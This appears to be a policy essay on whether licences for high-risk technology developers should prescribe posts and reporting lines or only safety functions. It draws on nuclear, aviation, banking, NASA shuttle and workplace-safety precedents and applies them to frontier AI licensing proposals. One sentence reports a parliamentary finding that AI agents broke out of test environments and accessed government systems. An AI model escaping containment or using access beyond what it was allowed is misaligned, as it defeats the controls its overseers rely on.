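# Should a licence dictate how a high-risk technology developer is organised, or only which safety functions it must perform?

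## What a licence can require of a firm's organisation

A licence is a permission that a firm must obtain from the state before carrying on an activity, and that the state can later withdraw. Governments license nuclear sites, airlines, banks and drug manufacturers. A licence normally comes with conditions that the firm must meet for as long as it operates. Most conditions concern equipment, procedures and records, but some concern how the firm is organised, such as who makes a safety decision, who checks it, whom the checker answers to, and how many qualified people the firm employs.

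Licence conditions on a firm's organisation range from prescribed structures to functional requirements, with many possibilities in between. A prescribed structure fixes posts, committees, staffing numbers or reporting lines. A functional requirement names a safety task and leaves the firm to decide who performs it and where in the organisation they work.

### Licences and the tools that come with them

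General law works without any application. An employer can open a workshop tomorrow, under the same safety statute as every other employer, and the inspector usually turns up later, sometimes only after an accident. Under a licensing regime the activity is unlawful until the regulator agrees to it, so the firm has to make its case while the regulator can still refuse. Approval of a single product also comes beforehand, but its subject is the product. A regulator that approves a drug has judged the drug, and may know little about how the company's board works. (The line blurs in practice, because a regulator can make approval depend on how the firm developed and tested the product.)

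Britain's standard nuclear site licence illustrates the tools available to a regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out its 36 conditions in full, covering everything from boundary fences to decommissioning. The conditions apply continuously. One requires management systems that "give due priority to safety", and another requires adequate money and staff. The regulator can also notify an operator that it needs consent before starting up a plant. If the regulator directs the operator to shut down a plant or process, the operator may not restart it without consent.

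Some organisational requirements are entry conditions, which an applicant must meet to get the licence. *Management personnel required*, a US aviation rule in the eCFR (the online text of the federal regulations), makes each applicant for one class of operating certificate show that it has enough managers, including at least a director of operations.

An equivalence clause lets a firm use a different structure if it shows the regulator that the structure is as safe. US airlines, for example, must have five kinds of full-time manager, or people in equivalent positions. Under the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, the Federal Aviation Administration may approve other positions, or fewer, if the airline shows that it can still operate "with the highest degree of safety". The airline must base its case on the kind of operation, the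 number and type of aircraft, or the area it flies in, so a general belief that its own way of organising is better is not enough.

Change control is a duty to assess a reorganisation, notify the regulator of it or seek approval before making it. Condition 36 of the British nuclear licence requires the operator to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, rank such changes by their safety significance, and document why each is safe. The licence contains no organisation chart, but the regulator can order the operator to halt a reorganisation already under way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *LC 36*, a guide for its inspectors, repeats the basic duty in the same words. The American airline rule has a much weaker version of this duty. The airline must report a change of person or a vacancy in a listed post within ten days, and can do so after the event.

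### Six levels of specificity

Rules about a firm's organisation differ in how much they let the firm decide, and most fit on a six-level scale.

A level 1 rule states only an outcome. Condition 34 of the British nuclear licence requires the operator to keep radioactive material from leaking, so far as is reasonably practicable, but the operator decides how to organise itself to do so. A level 2 rule names a function the operator must perform. Condition 14 requires "adequate arrangements for the production and assessment of safety cases". A safety case is the documented argument that a plant is safe, and the condition does not specify who must assess it.

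At level 3, a licence still specifies the function, but it also requires whoever performs it to have certain organisational properties, such as independence, resources or authority to stop work. The US rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants (Appendix B to part 50 of Title 10) is an example. In the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, the people who perform quality assurance must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom to identify quality problems". They must also report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety. The rule therefore restricts whom they can report to by requiring this independence, without specifying a job title.

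Level 4 requires specific job titles. The airline rule, for example, requires a Director of Safety, a Director of Operations, a Director of Maintenance, a Chief Inspector and a Chief Pilot for each category of aircraft. Level 5 specifies a reporting line or a board seat. For large American bank holding companies, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the chief risk officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The eCFR has the same wording for certain savings and loan holding companies.

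A level 6 licence fixes the whole organisation chart or the staffing numbers and requires approval for changes. The nearest rule in the British nuclear licence is condition 13, which applies this kind of control only to the nuclear safety committee that advises the operator. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The regulator approves the committee's terms of reference and any amendments, and can object to a member, who must then leave the committee.

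Higher numbers mean more detail, not necessarily more safety. The airline rule requires a qualified, full-time Director of Safety, but it lets the airline define that person's duties and authority in its own manual and does not mention independence from cost or schedule pressure. The nuclear quality-assurance rule does not require a specific post, but it requires firms to give their checkers more protection.

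A condition's level can also change while its wording stays the same. Many of the British conditions let the regulator call in part of the operator's "arrangements" for approval, after which the operator may not alter that part without the regulator's approval. If the approved part describes a department, a condition that began by requiring only a function (level 2) ends up fixing a structure, which the operator designed but can no longer change freely.

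### One requirement written six ways

The illustrative clauses below all address the same subject, so that the differences between them are easier to see. That subject is independent challenge of the decision to put a hazardous product into service, which means that someone other than the people who built the product tests the argument that it is ready before it is released. None of the clauses comes from an actual licence. Each stands alone, though a real licence could combine several.

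| Level | The clause | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome only | "The licensee shall ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that no product it puts into service causes serious harm to the public." | Records of harm and near misses. The inspector asks about challenge only as evidence of what the firm could practicably have done. |
| 2. Function | "The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements to challenge the safety case for a product before putting it into service, and shall record each objection and its answer." | The files on past releases: whether a challenge took place, how searching it was, whether it changed anything. |
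| 3. Function with organisational properties | As level 2, and: "Whoever makes the challenge shall have had no part in developing the product, shall gain nothing in pay or promotion from its release, shall see all test results, and may hold the release until the board has answered in writing." | Bonus rules, appraisals, access logs, interviews with the challengers. Whether anyone has ever held a release, and what happened to them afterwards. |
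| 4. Named post | "The licensee shall employ a full-time, suitably qualified Head of Release Safety, who shall challenge each safety case before release." | A name, a contract, a record of qualifications, any period of vacancy, a signature on each file. |
| 5. Named reporting line | As level 4, and: "The Head of Release Safety shall report directly to the board's risk committee, which alone may appoint, appraise or dismiss the holder." | Committee minutes, the appointment letter, who wrote the last appraisal. |
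| 6. Whole chart or numbers | "The licensee shall maintain a Release Safety Department of at least twelve qualified reviewers, organised as in Schedule 1, and shall not change the chart or the numbers without the regulator's approval." | A headcount, a comparison of the department with the schedule, letters of approval for every change. |

Anyone can establish in an afternoon whether a named post (level 4) is vacant. Checking that a function has the required properties (level 3), such as an independent reviewer, takes judgement, and the firm can dispute the result. It could, for example, contest whether someone who advised the development team for a fortnight had "no part" in the product. But an inspector who checked only the last three clauses could find every requirement met at a firm whose reviewers have never stopped anything. This is paper compliance, in which the firm has the post,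 unit or document without the safety work that the rule was meant to secure. Inspectors can guard against it at any level by checking what the firm does as well as what its documents say. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's technical guide on organisational change directs its inspectors to judge both a licensee's arrangements and their implementation.

A regulator can attach the two tools for organisation to almost any of these clauses. If it adds "or under another arrangement that the licensee shows to be at least as independent" to the reporting-line clause, the firm recovers some freedom but carries the burden of proof. The regulator could also add to the function-with-properties clause a duty to notify it thirty days before changing who makes the challenge, which would give it change control over a structure that it never prescribed. A regulator worried about careless reorganisation therefore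 does not, for that reason alone, need to write the firm's organisation chart into the licence.

### Means, ends and two unhelpful labels

People who debate regulation usually sort rules into three types. Prescriptive regulation specifies an action or a piece of equipment, such as a particular type of valve. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and manage their own risks, and the regulator then checks the plans and whether firms carry them out.

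"Prescriptive" and "performance-based" are unreliable labels for distinguishing required structures from required functions. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, had the task of comparing prescriptive with performance-based rules. It concluded that people used both labels inconsistently and replaced them with two plainer distinctions. The first is whether a rule requires an action (a means) or a result (an end). The second is between "micro" requirements, which address one contributor to a problem, and "macro" requirements, which direct the firm's attention to the problem as a whole. The report's second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, combines these distinctions and gives examples of each of the four resulting types of rule.

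| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (micro) | Install a particular type of valve | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| System-wide (macro) | Set up and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The old labels fit rules in the bottom left cell poorly. These rules require a firm to have a safety management programme but set no level of safety that the programme must reach. People often call them performance-based anyway, because the firm may design the programme itself. The committee says such rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves". Coglianese, the legal scholar whose work the committee adapted for its scheme, describes them as "mandated actions aimed to induce managers to focus on the ultimate problem".

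On the six-level scale, only the outcome rule (level 1) requires a result. The other levels, from a bare function to a full organisation chart, prescribe means of achieving it. People who want a licence to specify functions and people who want it to specify an organisation chart therefore both favour prescription. They disagree about how much of the firm's internal organisation the rule should settle, a difference that the usual distinction between performance-based and prescriptive regulation doesn't capture.

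The committee doubts that a regulator can avoid this argument by staying at level 1 when the hazards are catastrophic. Major accidents are rare, so a firm's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. Liability may not deter firms enough either, because they can believe that an accident will not happen to them, and insurance or bankruptcy limits what they would pay. The committee's case for rules about management rests on the presumption that steady attention to risk lowers the chance of disaster, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". Such rules also depend on a regulator with the expertise to judge each firm's plans, and on firms with the capacity to carry them out.

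One limit of the four-way scheme for this question is that it classes both a duty to analyse risks and a duty to appoint a Director of Safety as means, without distinguishing between them. The committee knew that rules of the same type vary greatly in structure, and it thought the details could matter as much as the type. It also found the usual lists of pros and cons too often anecdotal. In its case studies of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in four countries, regulators mixed types within a single regime.

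### Proposals to license frontier AI

Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed licensing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, sets out the options. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A deployment licence, modelled on drug approval, would let a developer release a new model widely once it had shown compliance with safety standards. The white paper also considers a licence to develop models, because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally while still testing them. It notes that either licence could apply to the activity or to the company.

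For the development licence, the white paper suggested requiring protection against theft and "risk-reducing organizational practices", such as a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Those are functions (level 2). Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, stayed at much the same level. He opened with the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive in November 2023, a clear case of trouble in a company's internal organisation, but the licence requirements he listed were information security, testing of models and monitoring after release. He also cited a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that called for licensing advanced models. Both papers left largely open who inside the company should be able to block a release.

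Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that requiring one for the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted. Systems have changed since then, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

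Even so, as of November 2026 a developer needs no licence of this kind to train or release a frontier model in the United Kingdom, the United States or Australia. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to the same Commons committee. American federal bills with mandatory duties have yet to become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules. New York comes closest to a licence in form. Large developers must register there through a portal by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but registration gives the state a list of firms, and nothing in that account suggests that the state can turn one away. Australia's government has announced duties for frontier companies that wish to operate there, but there is no draft legislation so far, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier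 AI* (2026) explains. A draft bill that the developer Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would, unlike a licence, put the burden on the government, which would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

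## The case for prescribing posts and reporting lines

People who want a licence to prescribe posts and reporting lines doubt that a firm left to itself will give its safety staff enough independence. Pay, promotion and hierarchy can weaken safety work even in a firm where everyone means well.

### Safety is harder to measure than output

A plant manager's output appears in the accounts every month, but their safety work shows up mostly as accidents that don't happen. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the implications for pay in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on those measures.

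Suppose there are two tasks, output and safety, and the employer can measure only output. The best bonus for a unit of output is then:

bonus = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on output, and B2 is the value of one more unit of effort on safety. C11 and C22 measure how fast each task gets more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C12 measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The ratio C12/C22 is therefore the safety effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of effort on output. The denominator of the formula accounts for risk, so the bonus shrinks as the worker's dislike of risk (r) or the noise in the output measure (σ²) grows.

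If risk is ignored, the denominator equals 1. If a unit of effort on either output or safety is worth £10, and each extra unit on output displaces 0.8 units of safety effort, the extra unit brings in £10 and loses £8, so the best bonus is £2. An employer who ignored safety would pay £10. If the worker could swap one kind of effort for the other without limit, any bonus on output, however small, would end the safety work.

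An employer who gives both tasks to one person must therefore accept weak incentives for output or neglected safety. Holmström and Milgrom's way out is to split the job. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and earns a strong bonus. Another takes the tasks that are hard to measure, on something close to a flat salary, and loses no money by being thorough. (The model relies on people doing a certain amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for most safety engineers.)

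A firm might not create separate jobs unless a licence requires them, even if they are useful, because neighbours and customers bear some of the cost of an accident and the firm counts only the part it pays. A firm that values safety effort at £3 instead of £10 will set the bonus at £7.60, and it has much less reason to split the job.

The model supports only separate jobs, not separate reporting lines. But if a safety reviewer reports to a production manager who earns a bonus for output, the manager faces the same conflict between safety and output. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found this arrangement at NASA. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety organisations reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. At the Marshall center, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw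 development of the shuttle's hardware.

Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, made the general argument for separate lines of command while he held that job. Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, wrote that without them "one imperative or the other must dominate". In his version, separation protects the project as well as safety, because engineers who never see a budget will pursue perfection at any price.

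Separating safety review from production can make safety one department's business. A production manager whose bonus depends only on output has every reason to leave safety to the reviewer. The best reply comes from the US Navy's reactor programme, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) held up as a model after the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven. A technical authority there controls the safety requirements, and line managers must meet them and cannot waive them. Safety matters are "not merely relegated to an independent safety organization". A licence could copy this by leaving safety duties on line managers and giving the safety officer the power to set and waive standards, but creating a safety department alone would not answer the objection.

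### Warnings get lost on the way up

Suppose warnings must pass through four managers to reach the board, and each manager independently blocks 20% of the warnings they receive. The first passes on 80%, the second passes on 80% of those, and so on, until 41% reach the board. If warnings had to pass through only one manager, 80% would reach the board. These figures are illustrative, and real blocking rates surely vary with the firm, the manager and the kind of warning.

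The calculation depends heavily on each manager blocking warnings independently. If all four agree about which warnings matter, the first blocks the 20% they would all stop, and the other three pass on the rest. The board then receives 80% of warnings through either chain, so the shorter one has no advantage.

Foam from the fuel tank hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the programme's leaders had decided that the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began, and every manager knew the party line that no danger to the flight was expected. Adding or removing one manager in the chain would probably have changed little. But the Board also found that the team assessing the debris had little direct contact with the team managing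 the mission, and called this the most compelling single reason why communication was so poor. Where managers think alike, a direct line helps if the person at the other end doesn't share their view, so the officer's independence matters more than the number of management layers.

A direct line can also supplement the ordinary one. The long chain blocks 59% of warnings and the short one blocks 20%. If each warning travels by both routes, and the routes fail independently, both block it 12% of the time, so 88% of warnings arrive. The Navy's reactor programme also uses redundant paths for reporting problems. The Board listed these, and an insistence on airing minority opinions, among the reasons for the programme's success.

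Managers also block warnings for good reasons, and a board that heard everything would soon stop listening. Suppose there are 1,000 warnings a year, ten of them about something that could kill people. If managers block at random, the long chain delivers about 410 warnings, four of them grave, and the short chain delivers 800, eight of them grave. No board of part-time directors will read 800 warnings, so the officer has to sort them. An officer who passes on nine of the ten grave warnings and 5% of the others sends the board about 59 a year, which is manageable. Sorting answers the objection, but it makes the officer a filter too, and perhaps the most important one in the firm.

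### Outsiders can check a post

A regulator can more easily check whether a required post is filled than whether a firm challenges its own decisions well. Judging the quality of that challenge takes staff who understand the technology about as well as the firm does, and the firm can usually pay them more. A vacant post is easy to spot and hard to dispute, so even a new regulator could act on one before anyone is hurt. Employees and journalists can notice a vacancy too. Firms also benefit, because they know when they have complied.

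The usual complaint about prescribing posts and reporting lines is that it encourages developers to comply only on paper. The safety organisation that NASA built after Challenger is an example. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in 1990. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the auditors thought the structure might have looked adequate, but the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

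A defender of prescribed posts can accept that finding, because a source of funding is as easy to check as a job title. The licence can also require a separate budget for the post, a named appraiser and a rule on who may dismiss the officer, and an inspector can verify each from documents. Documents can confirm that the officer is in a position to do good work, but not that the officer does it.

### What the law can do for the person in the post

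A firm that creates a safety post can abolish it, merge it into something else or leave it without funding. In the early 1960s, NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human space flight programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that the office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. When NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters in 1986, it abolished the position of Chief Engineer.

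A firm cannot quietly drop a post that its licence requires. It can dismiss the officer who holds the post, but it must then find a replacement, and its permission to operate is at risk until it does. This gives the officer some bargaining power. A firm may shrug off an ordinary manager's threat to resign over a safety decision, but it has to take the officer's threat seriously because it would have to explain the departure to the regulator. The reporting line strengthens the officer's position further, since a chief executive who wants to overrule the officer has to expect the board to hear about it.

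The firm still chooses the officer, though, and may be able to offer them a better job afterwards. The officer also works every day among people who want to release the product, and over time may come to see things as they do, which is known as capture. In the earlier illustration, an officer who blocked three warnings in five would leave the board slightly worse informed than the chain of four managers did.

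The law can make a safety officer harder to capture. It can set a fixed term, bar bonuses that depend on output, and let only a board committee appoint or dismiss the officer. It could also let the regulator object to an appointment, as Britain's nuclear regulator can for members of an operator's safety committee. The director of the US Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, long enough to outlast most of the people who might pressure him. But these protections would also shelter an officer who was bad at the job, and none of them stops an officer from sincerely agreeing with everyone else. The case for requiring a post is much stronger if the post has these protections than if it is only a title. Lawmakers have accepted some version of this argument for airline Directors of Safety and for the chief risk officers of large banks.

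### Columbia and the office without authority

NASA is a government agency and holds no licence to fly, but its experience is close to a test of the prescribed post. The Challenger commission asked for a safety office that would be independent of NASA's programmes, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and have a head who reported directly to the Administrator. NASA created the office in July 1986, so on paper it had a named reporting line to the top (level 5). Seventeen years later NASA lost Columbia. The investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but they found that its staff had been largely silent.

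NASA adopted the reporting line that the commission recommended but left out most of what would have made it effective. Opponents of prescribed structure could fairly cite the outcome as a failure of that approach, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the head of the new office never got direct authority and that safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and centres for money. NASA did not centralise that funding after the 1990 audit or at any other time before the accident. In 1999 a review team found the safety organisation insufficiently independent. In 2002 a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission, and proposed giving one a "third key" to each launch, alongside NASA and its contractor.

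Still, structure was only part of the problem. NASA had also cut its workforce, handed much safety work to a contractor and removed more than half of its mandatory inspection points. A better reporting line would not have restored the lost inspection staff.

The Board considered three remedies: better policies and procedures, grounding the shuttle, and changing the organisation that controlled its technology. It judged that the last had the best chance. In its recommendations, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would:

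- develop and maintain technical standards, and be the only body able to waive them
- analyse trends, risks and hazards across the whole shuttle system, and own the hazard-reporting systems
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch
- approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle, which the Board wanted before any flights beyond 2010.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct line authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. NASA was to prepare a detailed plan for these changes before flying again and report to Congress on it every year.

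The central change was in who could waive a standard. Over 22 years the programme had come to treat foam strikes as routine maintenance, and under the new arrangement it could not have made that decision alone. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal. This goes well beyond creating a post with access to the boss. But in its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the Board describes the attributes of a safer organisation and expressly declines to give "a detailed organizational prescription". Columbia therefore supports fixing certain powers, budgets and lines of command, but gives little support for prescribing the rest of the organisation.

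The evidence behind the recommendation was suggestive at best. The Board cited the Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks US Air Force launches. Those launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Board chose these organisations because they had done well, and Air Force and commercial launches differ in more than who checks them. The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of structure from that of money, training or the rockets themselves. The Board also warned that extra protective layers add complexity and are "not always the best choice".

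### What NASA did with the recommendation

NASA (2004) described a new Engineering and Safety Center that was already providing independent testing, analysis and review. The agency also set up an independent technical authority, then changed how it worked about a year later, under Griffin. The task group monitoring NASA's return to flight was divided over the wider reforms. In August 2005 its co-chairmen thought the shuttle safer than in 2003 and the effort to reshape the agency commendable, if imperfect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*. Seven members were less satisfied. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, warned that judging the recommendations one at a time might suggest more progress than the effort as a whole had made.

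The arrangement that lasted has two chains of command, one for programmes and one for the institution, which includes its engineers and safety staff. The chains meet only at the top, and either can appeal upwards when they cannot agree. Griffin gives the example of STS-121, a shuttle flight in 2006. Programme managers decided to launch, but the other chain appealed because foam might again come off the tank. The dispute went up to Griffin, as head of the agency. He let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. The appeal meant that he made the decision and was responsible for it. The arrangement also suggests how to avoid overloading a board, since a dispute reaches the top only if nobody lower down can settle it.

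NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three Technical Authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters, and present them as carrying out the Board's recommendation. The Board had asked for a single engineering authority, so NASA kept the principle but changed the form. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that one of the agency's senior councils decided to keep both the structure and its independent funding. By then the two chains of command had lasted more than ten years.

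Whether it made flights safer is much harder to say. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia, until 2011, without losing a crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of flying 22 more without a loss.

### A federal charter for AI companies

The fullest recent attempt to apply this thinking to AI developers is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released on 1 October 2026. Despite its name, it is a legislative framework that nobody has introduced in Congress as a bill. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, still described it as a proposal on 4 December. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would approve companies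 worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes how the proposed charters would affect a company's organisation. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer reporting to the board. Three board seats would go to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

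These provisions fit the arguments for prescription well. The officer reports directly to the board, bypassing managers who might block a warning, and the safety specialist gives the officer at least one director who can follow a technical dispute. An outsider could check all of this from a list of directors and a file of signed forms. The union and public-interest seats instead change whose interests the board represents. That matters if the main worry is a captured officer and a like-minded board, but neither director would necessarily know whether a model was safe.

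The sworn certification gives a manager a personal reason not to neglect safety, which is hard to do through pay. A precedent is a draft of SB 1047, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, which required a yearly certification under penalty of perjury from the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Jayapal's version would require one four times a year. Its weakness is that perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a cynical executive will arrange to know less, though a careful one will ask more questions before signing. The independent officer is some protection against this, because an executive can't easily claim ignorance of a warning that the board has discussed.

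In Broadband Breakfast's account, the officer has a reporting line, but the account mentions no power to stop a release and no rule on who may dismiss the officer. The government would hold the power to stop a release. It would test high-risk systems beforehand and could order a shutdown. This choice is defensible, but it makes the officer more like NASA's safety chief of 1986 than the authority the Columbia investigators wanted.

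Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal defends the charter by comparing it with the regulation of older industries. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) likens it to national bank charters, for their constant oversight and structural separation, and to the federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. She repeats the comparison in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), where she traces the risks of AI to profit motives and market structure. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsed the framework on similar grounds. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Khan said that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have for generations had to "meet public terms before they do business"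 and that AI companies should be no different.

The comparison with the industries on Khan's list is a strong argument for licensing, but a weaker one for requiring a chief safety officer and reserved seats, because those industries do not all face the same kind of requirements. Large American bank holding companies must have a chief risk officer with a prescribed reporting line, which is close to what Jayapal proposes. The British nuclear licence mostly specifies what an operator must achieve and lets the operator decide who reports to whom.

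## The case for specifying functions and leaving structure to the firm

People who favour functional requirements think other licences should leave reporting lines to the operator, as the British nuclear licence does. They accept that safety work needs people, money and authority. But they doubt that a regulator knows how a firm should arrange them, and they expect a firm that copies the regulator's organisation chart to feel less responsible for what happens.

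### What a firm knows about itself

A structure that suits one firm can be useless in another. The illustrative level 6 clause required a Release Safety Department of twelve reviewers, who would make up 0.24% of the staff in a firm of 5,000 and 30% in a firm of 40. The regulator could scale the number to firm size, but firms also differ in how many products they make, how much work they contract out, and where in the process a product becomes dangerous.

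The regulator also knows less about how a firm works than the firm's own staff do. The most important safety decision may be made at a weekly engineering meeting that isn't on the organisation chart. The staff know which meeting that is and can have a reviewer attend it. A regulator writing one rule for a whole industry would probably assign the reviewer to the board, which might not hear about a problem until the product is finished and customers are waiting for it.

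Organisation charts written into a licence also go out of date. If a regulator takes five years to write a rule and firms reorganise every two, the rule will describe firms as they were two reorganisations ago. The regulator could approve each departure from the chart, but this would delay every reorganisation, including those that would make the firm safer. The US nuclear regulator once wrote organisation charts into reactor licences and later removed them.

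The last argument is that specifying only functions makes it harder for a firm to shift blame to the regulator after an accident. A firm that built a required department can tell the court that it did what the regulator asked, while a firm that designed its own arrangements has to defend them. But if the regulator approved those arrangements, the firm can cite the approval almost as easily. The argument is therefore strongest where the regulator inspects arrangements without approving them in advance, though the regulator then gives up some control.

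### The Robens report

Much of this reasoning goes back to a British committee on safety at work, led by Lord Robens, which reported in 1972 that there was too much law, and of the wrong kind. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, a review written fifty years later, the committee complained that nine main groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them, and that much of the detail seemed irrelevant to the real problems. It also complained that under two of the main Acts, officials had recently taken five years on average to turn a first draft into a regulation, and fifteen in one case. Even so, the law did not cover some 5 to 8 million workers, according to Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*.

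The committee thought that having so many rules did harm. *Self‐regulation and Health and Safety* explains that, in the committee's view, the system taught people to rely too much on the state and too little on their own responsibility and effort. Inspection could not make up for this. A speech in Hansard's *Safety and health at work* cites 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each. The speaker concluded that the risk of being caught was far too small to be the only motive for safer work.

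The committee recommended a single framework of law and a national authority to replace the separate administrations, the employment secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1972). The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act followed in 1974. It gives employers general duties and requires those with five or more employees to write down their safety policy and their organisation for carrying it out, but it does not prescribe what that organisation should be. Robens called this approach self-regulation, but it came with a new regulator that could hold firms to account.

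Critics found the philosophy naive. According to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022), Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together, and Robert Baldwin thought the report gave a distorted view of rules and enforcement. Kinnersly's point is serious for any hazardous industry, because a firm and its neighbours want different things when safety is expensive. HSM's article credits the Act with cutting deaths at work from more than 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to about a tenth of that, but part of the fall came from Britain closing most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over those decades.

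Robens's complaints about delay and responsibility apply well to rules that dictate organisation charts. His complaint about the number of inspectors doesn't apply to an industry of a dozen large developers, since a regulator could visit them all every month. Most of the rules he wanted to cut concerned machinery and premises, so his report supports leaving reporting lines to the firm, but only by analogy.

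### When to regulate management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, proposed a general test for when a regulator should leave the means to the firm, which Robens had not done. They divide a firm's activity into three stages. Management-based regulation applies to planning, rules about methods apply to acting, and rules about results apply to output.

The choice of instrument depends on how alike the firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the outputs that matter to society, such as emissions or injuries. Firms are alike in this sense if they operate in similar ways and their technology is stable over time.

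| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs cheap to measure** | Rules about results or about methods can work | Rules about results |
| **Outputs costly to measure** | Rules about methods | Rules about management |

If the regulator can measure results, it can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. If it can't, but the firms are alike, it can study the problem once and require the same method of all of them. If it can't measure results and the firms differ, their better knowledge of their own operations is most valuable, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest. Coglianese and Lazer claim only that the alternatives are likely to work badly there, not that management-based regulation will work.

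A developer of hazardous technology usually belongs in the bottom right cell. Its products are new and change quickly, and the output that matters most, a disaster, has probably never happened. Suppose one firm has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of ten clean years and the second about a 99% chance, so a regulator that sees ten clean years learns almost nothing about which of the two firms it is looking at. Near misses are more common, but the National Academies committee warned that they may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as enforceable targets. The committee thought they could still help a regulator see whether its rules were working.

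Coglianese and Lazer were thinking mainly of differences in production methods, and firms may differ less in the structures they need. Two developers can use very different methods and still have the same trouble with managers who want to release a product on time. If every firm needs a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the release, a uniform rule may suit them all.

American and Canadian pipeline regulators require operators to protect steel pipes from rust with a low-voltage current, because engineers understand rust well and the remedy works almost everywhere, as the National Academies committee explains. Damage from digging depends much more on the location, so although American operators must all use a system that lets people call before they dig, each also writes its own damage-prevention programme. A supporter of functional requirements has to show that the best way to organise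 safety work varies between firms, much as digging risks vary between locations. That seems right for headcounts and departments, but much more doubtful for the independence of the reviewer.

### A duty to look for danger

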